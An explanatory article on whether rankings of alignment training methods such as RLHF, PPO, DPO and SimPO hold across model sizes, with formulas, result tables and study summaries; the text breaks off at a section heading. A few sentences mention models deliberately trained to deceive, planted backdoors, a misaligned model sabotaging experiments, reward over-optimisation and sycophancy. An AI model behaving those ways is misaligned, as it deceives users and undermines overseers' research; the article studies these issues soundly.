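# Do rankings of alignment methods hold as models grow and capability gaps widen?

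## What it means for a ranking of alignment methods to hold

Alignment methods are techniques for making an AI system act as its developers and users intend. For language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, most of these techniques involve extra training. Researchers show a model good answers, reward it for answers that people prefer, or train it on hostile requests until it stops complying with them. Several methods can usually serve the same purpose, so researchers compare them, mostly on models far smaller than the ones the public uses, and recommend the best one for larger models. That advice is sound only if the ranking stays the same when the models change. Scattered experiments have tested whether it does.

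### Models, training and supervisors

A language model's size usually means its parameter count, the number of weights that training adjusts. A 7B model has seven billion parameters. A model family is a series of models from one developer that share architecture, data and training recipe and differ mainly in size. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a family ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters for research that compares models of different sizes.

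Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection. They then fine-tune it, which means training it for a shorter time on narrower material. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), that material consists of example answers. A technique called LoRA reduces the computing resources fine-tuning needs by leaving the original weights fixed and training only small matrices added to them.

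De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) report a typical small experiment of this sort in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They used LoRA to train a 4B model on maths answers with the final result in a box, then counted how often the model boxed its answers to questions unrelated to maths. After training on the examples alone, it did so 10.3% of the time. Adding a sentence that stated the rule before each example raised the rate to 94.5%. They ran each variant with three seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in a run, and the spread between seeds shows how much of a result is luck. Another variant, which gave the model no training signal on the box itself, reached 97.4%, but de la Fuente and Conmy declined to call the extra 2.9 points an improvement.

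Many tasks have no single right answer for a model to copy. For these, researchers collect preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. They train a reward model on these pairs to score any answer, then use reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards answers that score well. When humans judge the answers, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

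A supervisor or judge may know less than the model whose answers it marks. The capability gap is how far its performance, not its size, falls below the model's. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a 0.5B chat model teaches a 4B model. The weak teacher represents humans, and the strong student represents a future system much smarter than humans.

### Why researchers use small models

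The most obvious reason is computing time. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), one LoRA run takes 20 to 75 minutes on a single data-centre GPU. At that rate, comparing five methods with three seeds each would take fifteen runs and less than a day, so a researcher has time to start again if the setup is wrong.

Fine-tuning a model freely or looking at its internal activations requires the weights, which the developers of the strongest systems mostly keep private. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that regulators should make these developers publish a small "analog" of each frontier model, with 0.5% to 5% of its parameters and trained on the same data. They estimate that an 8B analog would cost about $93,000.

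The third reason is safety. A sufficiently capable and badly aligned model could sabotage experiments on it. Some experiments also need a clean baseline. When researchers plant a fault in a model to test whether a detection method finds it, comparing that model with the unaltered copy is useless if the copy already has hidden faults. For both reasons, the forum essay *AIs at the current capability level may be important* predicts that some safety research will stay on weaker models that people have grounds to trust.

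The same essay makes an economic argument that reliance on small models will grow once AI systems run the experiments. Suppose an experiment takes a million forward passes (single runs of a model over an input), and setting it up takes a thousand passes by an AI researcher of the same size. Spending ten times as much labour to move the experiment to a model that uses a hundredth of the compute would cut the total from about a million passes to the equivalent of 20,000. This arithmetic assumes that the small experiment is as informative as the large one, which is the question at issue. The essay also acknowledges that today's models differ greatly from the ones that cause the most worry, and that this makes present work less valuable.

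A testbed is an experimental setup that stands in for the systems researchers care about. The 2023 proposal *Model Organisms of Misalignment* argued for building testbeds by deliberately training models to deceive, so that researchers could test which techniques catch or remove the deception. Its open questions included whether success at catching failures would scale with model size.

The proposal by Upadhyay and colleagues depends on the claim that interventions found in small open models "reliably transfer" to much larger ones. They cite experiments with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One vector that disabled a planted backdoor in a 0.5B model also worked, after a translation step, in models of 1.5B and 3B. Others transferred from 1B or 3B models to 8B models. The largest model tested is still small beside a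 frontier system, and applying the claim to anything larger is extrapolation. The experiments also don't test whether a ranking holds, because an intervention that still works in a larger model may no longer be the best one available.

### Three things that can happen to a difference

Take two methods, A and B, and a setting *s*, which can be a parameter count, a model family or a capability gap. Apply both methods in that setting, score the results on the same test so that higher is better, and subtract:

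D(*s*) = score of A at *s* − score of B at *s*

A positive D puts A ahead and a negative D puts B ahead. Measured scores wobble, and D wobbles more than either of them. If each score has a standard error of 1 point and the errors are independent, the standard error of D is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points, and a D of less than roughly 3 points is hard to tell from zero. (Formal tests need more care than this rule of thumb.)

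The numbers below are invented. Each score is the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses, with a standard error of 1 point. Before alignment training, the model refuses 40% at both sizes.

| Outcome | A, small | B, small | D(small) | A, large | B, large | D(large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order holds | 70 | 60 | +10 | 82 | 74 | +8 |
| Advantage lost | 70 | 60 | +10 | 81 | 80 | +1 |
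| Order reverses | 70 | 60 | +10 | 76 | 86 | −10 |

The small-model columns are the same in every row, so a researcher who has only those columns cannot tell which row applies. If they choose A on that evidence and A then loses its advantage, their result is about as good as B's, and they have wasted at most the extra resources A needs to run. If the order reverses, their result is ten points worse than B's.

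A ranking of methods can hold even as the margin between them changes. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared training objectives across model sizes and found that learning from ranked preferences did much better than imitating good examples, and that its lead often grew with model size. Comparing the methods only on small models would have given the right order but often understated the gap.

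A difference between methods can also be barely visible in small models and clear in larger ones, a case missing from the table. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compares five pretraining recipes at 1.7B and 3B. On its misalignment test, a recipe that builds in alignment from the first token of pretraining improved on ordinary pretraining by 2.2 points at 1.7B and 18.2 points at 3B. A team that could afford to train only the smaller size might well have dropped the idea.

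Five recipes make ten pairs, each with its own D, so the ranking can hold for some pairs and not for others. On the same study's test of how well the models follow a written constitution, two recipes score highest at both sizes, with 37% and 36% at 1.7B. Two of the others, at 30% and 28%, swap places between the sizes. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the swap may be noise, and it wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted the best recipe. Guessing would score 25% on this test, which leaves little room for differences between recipes at the smaller size.

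Real cases are rarely as clear as the invented rows. Tice and colleagues reported that models chose the aligned option about 75% of the time after training on stories about well-behaved AIs, and about 60% of the time after training on stories about badly behaved ones. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeats the comparison on a model the size of its o4-mini and adds the training that turns a language model into a reasoning model. On the original multiple-choice questions, the order held by a smaller margin. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, the average scores were statistically indistinguishable. The model, the later training and the tests had all changed, so the experiment cannot show which change caused the apparent loss of advantage.

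### Working, winning and being good enough

In the bottom row of the table, method A still works. The large model trained with it refuses 76% of harmful requests, which is more than the small model refused with the same method and 36 points above the untrained model. A lost first place because B improved faster. A researcher who tested only A at the larger size, against the untrained model, would correctly report that the method scales.

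Many checks at larger sizes test only one selected method. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). The agents worked on models of 2B to 7B, with about half an hour of training per attempt. For each failure, the researchers then tried one selected method on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, where it still beat the untrained baseline. This is useful evidence that the methods do more than exploit quirks of one small model. But the search had scored roughly 150 methods to find its winner, and the others were not tested on the larger model, so we don't know whether one of them would have come first there.

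A stable order can mislead in the opposite direction, because D measures only the difference between two methods, and that difference can be just as reliable when both are poor as when both are excellent. In the top row, A stays well ahead of B, but on the large model it still lets through 18 harmful requests in every hundred. If a developer can tolerate only one in a thousand, neither method is good enough, and knowing which is better doesn't help the developer decide whether to release the model.

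### A difference that changed sign in 2022

An early and much-cited sign change concerns the "alignment tax", the loss of capability that developers at the time worried RLHF would cause. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested for it on seven models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. They trained all seven to be helpful and harmless, then compared each with the same-sized model without this training on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and text completion.

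Let A be RLHF, B the plain model, and the score the average accuracy on those tests. When the prompt contained no worked examples, D was negative for the small models and positive at 13B and 52B. RLHF did not help the large models on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, and when the prompt included worked examples, D was about zero for the large models. Among models first trained on Python code, RLHF also hurt the small ones and helped the large ones on programming problems. Those gains were modest, and a plain code model with a well-chosen prompt did slightly better, so comparing only two methods can leave out a third that needs less training.

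Bai and colleagues warned in a footnote that studying alignment only on small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. Someone who had tested only the smaller models in their study would have concluded that RLHF reduces capability.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to size. Almost all the preference pairs came from conversations with 52B models, so the reward models had seen little text of the kind that small models write. Bai and colleagues raise this as a possible explanation, and they also found the small models harder to train stably. The multiple-choice questions listed the options in the prompt, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones, and made some of the improvements look more sudden than they perhaps were. The sign did change under that training procedure, but other factors varied along with parameter count. Little evidence has accumulated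 since. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) tabulates how various risks and costs move with model size, and its entry for an alignment tax that shrinks in larger models is based on this result and one other.

The finding also depended on the choice of score. Crowdworkers who compared answers judged that RLHF improved even models more than fifty times smaller than the 52B one, but the benchmark accuracy of small models fell. D was therefore positive at both ends of the size range when measured by crowdworker preference, but changed sign when measured by benchmark accuracy. Canale's table shows a similar split across studies of different risks. As models trained with RLHF grew, human testers found it harder to provoke them into harmful answers, but larger models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

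## PPO against DPO across model sizes and datasets

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in the RLHF training of early ChatGPT. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method introduced in 2023, trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. By 2024 the evidence looked contradictory, because the best-known commercial chatbots relied on PPO while DPO models often did best on academic benchmarks. PPO outperformed DPO in the main direct comparisons of 2024 and did worse in some later ones, but the studies differ in much more than model size.

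### The objective behind both methods

Both methods start from a model that has finished supervised fine-tuning, and from a set of preference pairs. PPO first needs a reward model, with r(x, y) as its score for answer y to prompt x. Its training assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, and an answer whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time.

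The language model then trains to maximise the average, over the answers it writes itself, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

The symbol π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to the text it was trained on. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as before loses 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 units of reward.

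PPO optimizes this objective in a loop. The current model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value model, predicts each score, and the actual score minus the prediction is called the advantage. PPO makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, but limits how far one update can shift these probabilities. The updated model then writes the next batch of answers.

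### Rewriting the objective without a reward model

DPO rests on the fact that this objective has an exact solution. The best possible model is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

It takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies them up for answers with high rewards. Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can be turned round to give the reward:

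r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the model in training in place of π* leaves a loss with no reward model in it:

Loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

averaged over the preference pairs. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is ln 2, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.626. The model never has to write an answer during training, which makes DPO much cheaper than PPO.

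*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves that any solution PPO can reach using a learned reward model also minimises the DPO loss, but that DPO has further solutions that PPO's objective rules out. The paper gives an example with three possible answers. The starting model gives the first two equal probability and never gives the third, and the only preference pair puts the first above the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second answer has probability zero, so a model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time scores as well as one that always gives the first. PPO's objective puts an infinite penalty on the third answer because the starting model never gives it. Real language models give every text at least a tiny probability, so the penalty is finite in practice, but PPO still applies it to the odd answers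 the model writes during training, whereas DPO trains only on the answers in its dataset.

### PPO's wins in 2024

Xu and colleagues tested PPO on dialogue, safety and programming. They also ran iterative DPO, in which the model generates new answers, a reward model or some other check sorts them into better and worse, and DPO trains the model on the sorted answers.

The programming experiment tests scaling directly by comparing three sizes of Code Llama on the same set of problems (APPS). Test cases, not a reward model, determined whether a program was correct, so reward model errors could not distort the comparison. For DPO, the base model wrote five programs per problem, and if none passed the tests, a solution from the dataset served as the correct example. The scores below are the percentage of introductory problems that a model solved within five attempts.

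| Model size | SFT only | Iterative DPO | PPO | PPO minus iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0 | 20.9 | 29.4 | +8.5 |
| 13B | 33.7 | 33.0 | 36.4 | +3.4 |
| 34B | 38.6 | 34.2 | 44.4 | +10.2 |

PPO beat iterative DPO at every size, including on the harder problems, where its lead was widest at 34B. Its advantage over plain SFT was less consistent, growing from nothing at 7B to almost six points at 34B.

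PPO's win at 34B depended on how it was tuned. With a batch size of 64 and none of the refinements that Xu and colleagues recommend, PPO solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, sixteen points fewer than iterative DPO. Rescaling the advantages within each batch raised this to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the model in training raised it to 44.4%. Model size, data and reward stayed the same, so tuning alone put PPO clearly ahead. This 26-point gain is far larger than any change in PPO's lead between model sizes. DPO also had some tuning, including a search over batch sizes. But on a second, harder programming benchmark, ordinary DPO at 34B solved nothing and produced meaningless code, which looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of the method.

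Tuning PPO mattered much less on dialogue. With Llama 2 7B, an independent reward model scored untuned PPO at 0.706 and tuned PPO at 0.718, compared with 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.611 for ordinary DPO. GPT-4, judging responses to 100 prompts, preferred PPO 36 times and iterative DPO 28 times, with 36 ties. The margin of eight has a standard error of about eight, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself.

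Iterative DPO gave safe answers slightly more often than PPO, at 99.9% to 99.5% with Llama 2 7B and 100% to 98.6% with the original Llama 7B. But PPO's answers were much more helpful with both models, which suggests that iterative DPO achieved some of its safety by giving less useful answers.

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on a single model, Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2. They trained it with each method on each of five preference datasets, using the same labelled pairs for both methods. They averaged scores from eleven benchmarks covering skills such as reasoning, coding, truthfulness and safety.

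PPO had a higher average than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 overall. The smallest of these differences are hard to interpret without repeated training runs. The choice of dataset mattered much more, with DPO's average ranging from 54.7 to 61.0 across the five.

The overall averages also hide differences between skills. PPO was 2.9 points better than DPO at coding and 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. Its reported 2.3-point lead on safety comes almost entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena conversations, where DPO made the model much less safe (scoring 67.3) and PPO reduced safety less (79.4). On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores differ by less than a point, and DPO is ahead on three. On truthfulness, PPO trailed by 8.0 points on the Nectar dataset but led by 2.2 on UltraFeedback.

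Ivison and colleagues also compared 13B and 70B reward models trained on UltraFeedback. The 70B model was much better at picking the best of sixteen answers, but using it for PPO raised the trained model's average score only from 62.2 to 62.8, and much of that gain came from a jump in grade-school maths. A 70B reward model trained on a broader mixture of data led to an average of 61.8, below the 62.2 with the 13B model. PPO beat DPO's 61.0 with all three reward models, so its lead on this dataset didn't depend on a particular one.

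### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In PPO training, a model can learn to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly but people would not like. One argument for DPO was that it has no reward model to exploit in this way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this exploitation by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of humans and training a second reward model to imitate it. Optimizing too hard against the second model can lower the gold score.

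Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found much the same pattern in DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which use the same pairs with differently shaped losses. They trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B to summarise Reddit posts, with seven values of β for each method, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human summaries. As the models drifted further from their starting point, their win rates rose and then fell. A formula from Gao and colleagues fitted the curves well:

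R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. With b positive, quality peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and then declines. Where β allowed a lot of drift, models were often at their best after a quarter of the data.

A model's size affected where it ended up on this curve. At the same settings, the 1B model drifted much further than the larger ones and began to deteriorate almost at once, while the 6.9B model was less prone to this. The 1B model also relied more on simple features of the data, such as answer length. IPO deteriorated less than DPO or SLiC, and hardly at all at 6.9B.

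These experiments had no PPO runs, so they can't rank PPO against DPO. They do show that using the same β across model sizes can make a comparison misleading. A value that suits a 7B model may push a 1B model past its peak, so a method can look bad at small scale only because its β was wrong for that size.

### Comparisons that PPO did not win

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, all using a 2B Gemma model. Each algorithm had the same search budget, with three values for each of three settings. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful and harmless assistant.

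PPO scored well below DPO. With a 7B model as judge, DPO's summaries beat the starting model's 69% of the time, while PPO's beat them 58% of the time. On the assistant task, the figures were 69% and 59%. These gaps are uncertain because the comparison used 200 prompts and the judge was right about 70% of the time, but PPO scored lower on both tasks. GRPO, a relative of PPO that replaces the value model with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt, scored 75% and 68%. PPO's weak result therefore doesn't extend to reinforcement learning in general.

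Model size, freshness of data and tuning all differ between this study and the 2024 results, and any of them could explain the apparent reversal between 2B and 13B. DPO in this study collected new preferences during training, which removes one of PPO's usual advantages. The tuning was also not entirely fair to PPO, despite the equal search budget. Spangher and colleagues varied PPO's learning rate, the weight of its drift penalty and the randomness of the sampled answers, but not batch size, which had mattered a great deal in the programming experiments.

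*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compares PPO, ordinary DPO, KTO and ORPO on the first Llama 7B. KTO learns from answers marked as good or bad, and ORPO combines preference training with SFT in one loss. All four methods used the same mixture of general and safety data for training. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests the models complied with, on prompts like those in training and on two unfamiliar sets.

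| Method | Familiar prompts | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 |

DPO was safer than PPO on the first two sets and about as safe on the third. KTO was slightly safer than PPO on familiar prompts but far less safe on unfamiliar ones, so changing the test data can reorder methods even when the models stay the same. The ranking also varied by measure. PPO's answers were more concise than DPO's, but DPO's were more often factually sound on unfamiliar instructions.

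Janiak and colleagues repeated the comparison, without PPO, on Qwen2, a different model family, and the ranking of DPO and KTO reversed. On BeaverTails, DPO's compliance rate was 42.4% and KTO's was 16.9%, and KTO also did clearly better on DataAdvisor. The differences are too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts, although only repeated training runs could rule out an unlucky run. The 0.4% compliance rate reported for the Qwen2 SFT model on BeaverTails looks like a misprint, because it contradicts the large drop in the model's safety score on the same prompts. The DPO and KTO compliance rates agree with their safety scores.

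### Fresh answers, a reward model or better tuning

The claim that PPO is generally better than DPO doesn't survive these results. The studies varied the following factors.

| Study | Model sizes | Data for DPO | Reward for the reinforcement-learning method | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 7B on chat; 7B, 13B, 34B on code | Fixed pairs and the model's own answers | Reward model on chat, test cases on code | Varied most for PPO |
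| Ivison and colleagues | 13B | Five fixed datasets | Reward models of 13B and 70B | Drift penalty varied for PPO |
| Rafailov and colleagues | 1B, 2.8B, 6.9B | Fixed pairs | None, as there was no PPO | Seven values of β |
| Spangher and colleagues | 2B | Collected during training | 2B reward model or a written rule | Same search budget for all |
| Janiak and colleagues | 7B | Fixed pairs | One reward model | Drift penalty tuned for PPO |

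One rival explanation for PPO's wins is that it learns from answers the current model has just written. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes the underlying problem as distribution shift. DPO learns from the starting model's answers, but the trained model has to continue from its own text, which may look quite different. Theory also supports this explanation. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarises a result by Song and colleagues that offline methods such as DPO need data covering the whole range of possible answers, while online methods can work with partial coverage.

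In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of fresh answers almost in isolation. They trained an 8B Llama model with DPO, varied how often the copy that writes the answers received the latest weights (never, or every 100, 10, 5 or single update), and compared these runs with GRPO. On a set of 500 maths problems, the starting model scored 47.4% and fully offline DPO 53.7%. GRPO and the versions of DPO with fresher answers all scored between 57.2% and 58.9%, too close to rank. The gap between offline and online training was much larger on open-ended instructions. Offline DPO won 53.2% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark, online DPO 83.1% and GRPO 75.2%, though GRPO came first on one of the four combinations of benchmark and judge.

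The offline run in this experiment also used answers from the model's own starting version, sorted by the same reward model or answer checker, but it had no answers from later versions. So in this setting, training on the model's own answers isn't enough unless they are refreshed as the model changes. Refreshing them every 100 updates was sufficient for maths.

*Humanline* (2025) summarises earlier results suggesting that online DPO closes much but not all of the gap to PPO, and that PPO trained on a fixed set of answers does about as well as offline DPO. Both findings fit the idea that training on newly generated answers matters more than the choice between PPO and DPO.

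Iterative DPO usually uses an explicit preference model to label new answers. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) reports controlled experiments that identify this model as a key factor in the method's success. An offline method that first trains such a model and then distils its judgements into the language model performed about as well as iterative DPO, with about 42% less training time. This suggests that fresh answers don't fully explain the advantage of iterative DPO. But they still helped a great deal in the experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, where the offline and online runs shared a reward model. Fresh answers and an explicit preference model probably both contribute, and PPO normally has both while ordinary DPO has neither.

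Tuning is the other rival explanation, and the programming results show that it can determine which method wins. It doesn't explain every result, because even untuned PPO beat both forms of DPO on dialogue. Training on fresh answers doesn't guarantee a win either, since the PPO model that complied with more harmful requests than DPO had also trained on its own fresh answers. Janiak and colleagues point out that PPO's safety depends heavily on its reward model. When they used that same reward model only to pick the best of sixteen SFT answers, the chosen answers still complied with 45% of the BeaverTails requests.

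There is much less evidence on model size. The Code Llama experiment compares PPO with a form of DPO at three sizes, and PPO led at all three. But it covers only one model family and one kind of task, uses test cases in place of a reward model, and trained DPO partly on programs that the base model had written. A newer comparison of models from 0.5B to 7B uses GRPO-type training instead of PPO. It remains open whether PPO would keep its lead as models grow if DPO were well tuned and trained on equally fresh answers.

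## Eight training algorithms compared from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tried to isolate the effect of model size by training one model family at four sizes with the same code, and reported that the ranking of methods reverses. SimPO did far worse than supervised fine-tuning at 1.5B parameters, but at 7B it came first and supervised fine-tuning came last. This is the most explicit report of a rank reversal among training methods, but much of the reversal depends on how the test parses the models' answers.

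### One family, one learning rate, one benchmark

Li started from the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5 at 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters, which were already trained to follow instructions. The main benchmark was GSM8K, which has 7,473 grade-school arithmetic word problems for training and 1,319 for testing. It measures a capability, so the results compare alignment methods only as ways of training a model. Every run made about 150 updates, each on eight problems, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ (which scales the size of each update).

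Five of the eight algorithms learn from fixed data. SFT trained models on GSM8K's reference solutions, while DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO used answers that models had generated for the training problems. The other three, SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO, are online methods related to GRPO, and in this study they used four answers per problem. They differ mainly in how they limit each update. For instance, SGRPO applies the limit to each token (a word or piece of a word), according to the documentation of oxRL, the software Li built for the study.

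Up to 3B, the main comparison trained all the weights. At 7B it used LoRA.

### How SimPO differs from DPO

DPO scores an answer by how much more likely training has made it than it was under the starting model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, objected that this is not the quantity that guides a model when it writes. Generation roughly favours text whose tokens have a high average log probability. Among the training pairs that DPO had put in the right order by its own score, almost half were in the wrong order by that average. SimPO trains on the average directly and needs no starting model for comparison:

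Loss = −log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/|y⁺| − log π(y⁻|x)/|y⁻| ] − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in answer y, and γ is a margin by which the preferred answer has to win.

Dividing by length prevents a bias toward long answers. Suppose the preferred answer has 50 tokens with an average log probability of −0.4, and the rejected one has 20 tokens with an average of −0.6. The totals are −20 and −12, so the rejected answer looks more likely only because it is shorter. A loss based on totals would make the model inflate the probability of long answers to compensate. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, one model's length-adjusted win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and it began to write long, repetitive text.

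The ratio γ/β is how far the preferred answer's average log probability per token must exceed the rejected answer's to reach the target margin. Meng and colleagues used a β of 2.0 or 2.5 and a γ of 0.3 to 1.6 in their four main configurations, for a ratio between 0.12 and 0.8. Li set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5, for a ratio of 5. Since e⁵ is about 148, Li's runs pushed the typical token of a preferred answer towards being 148 times as likely as the typical token of a rejected one. With the original settings, that factor was at most 2.2, and Meng and colleagues found that too large a margin makes the answers worse.

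Li says the DPO variants ran at their published default settings, but the values listed for SimPO are far from the published ones. SimPO's poor results on the smaller models may therefore be due as much to the settings as to the method.

### The reported orders

The first row below gives the developer's GSM8K scores for the same four models before any of this training, from *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). The other rows are from Li. All figures are percentages of test problems solved.

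| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, developer's score | 49.6 | 73.2 | 86.7 | 91.6 |
| Untrained, Li's score | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

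GSPO scored 19.9% at 0.5B parameters and 39.6% at 1.5B. CISPO failed at both sizes, scoring 0.2% and 5.2%, although it performed well in a larger study of reinforcement-learning recipes.

Li calls the change in rankings between 1.5B and 7B a complete reversal, and it was nearly complete. Among the five methods that ran at both sizes, every pair switched order except IPO and KTO. But SGRPO, the winner at 1.5B, was not tested at 7B. Li left out online training at 3B and 7B because each run needs two GPUs, so SimPO ranked first at 7B only among the methods trained on fixed data.

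The first two rows give reason to doubt that the other rows measure arithmetic ability. At every size, the developer's score for the untrained model is higher than the best score Li obtained after training, probably mostly because of differences in prompts and scoring. The 3B model also did worse than the 0.5B model, which would be surprising if the test measured problem-solving. Li attributes this to answers in the wrong format.

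### Strict and lenient scoring

The scores above come from strict scoring, which accepts an answer only if it appears in GSM8K's own format, after four hash signs. Lenient scoring takes the last number in the text as the answer. Li reports both scores in an appendix. XTuner, another training library, describes the same two modes in the code of its GSM8K scorer.

| Method | 1.5B strict | 1.5B lenient | 7B strict | 7B lenient |
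|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 55.6 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.8 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 43.1 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

(The 1.5B columns come from earlier runs than the main results, so the strict scores differ slightly.)

The choice of scorer hardly matters at 1.5B, but at 7B lenient scoring lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raises SFT's by 3.9. SimPO's lead over SFT shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.7, which is less than the standard error of about 1.5 points from having only 1,319 test problems. DPO moves into first place, and SimPO is the weakest of the four preference methods, as it was at 1.5B.

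Lenient scoring can also be wrong, because if a model gives the right answer in the right format and then keeps writing, the last number may belong to something else. A strict match does show that the model produced the correct number, so SimPO's strict score of 85.8% reflects correct answers. Taking the higher of the two scores for each model would put SimPO at 85.8%, DPO at 85.0% and SFT at 80.3%. SimPO and DPO would then be roughly tied, about five points ahead of SFT.

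The choice between strict and lenient scoring makes a far larger difference at 3B. The untrained model scored 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under lenient scoring. After training, the lenient scores were 44.3% for SFT, 42.9% for DPO and 40.6% for SimPO. SFT therefore raised the 3B model's strict score by almost eight points but lowered its lenient score by more than eighteen. A comparison of methods at this size can't be informative until somebody works out whether SFT improved the model or made it worse.

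### Is format the explanation or the flaw?

Li's explanation treats the format effect as real rather than an artefact, which would make format compliance the cause of the inversion. On this account, 7B models have enough capacity that they differ less in reasoning than in whether they present answers properly, and SimPO wins because training without a reference model encourages a model to learn the format by itself.

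This explanation has some merit. Following a required format is a real skill, and correct answers outside that format are useless to someone whose software can't read them. Among the four preference methods at 7B, SimPO also has the largest difference between strict and lenient scores, which is consistent with the explanation.

If a model ends every answer with the hash signs and the number, both scorers extract the same number and the difference is zero, so a positive difference isn't a sign of good formatting. SimPO's 4.9-point difference means that on at least 64 test problems the strict scorer found the right answer and the lenient one did not, most likely because more text with numbers followed the answer.

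The role of the reference model is doubtful too. Like SimPO, SFT doesn't use one, yet it had the most trouble with format at 7B. At 3B, SimPO's strict score was 33.7 points below its lenient one, the largest gap among the three trained models. The effect appears only at 7B, so if Li argued that it is specific to larger models, the evidence would come from a single size.

If the mechanism is right, the reversal would show only which method teaches a 7B model to put its answer where the scoring program checks for it, not which method makes the model better at arithmetic.

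### LoRA and the shared learning rate

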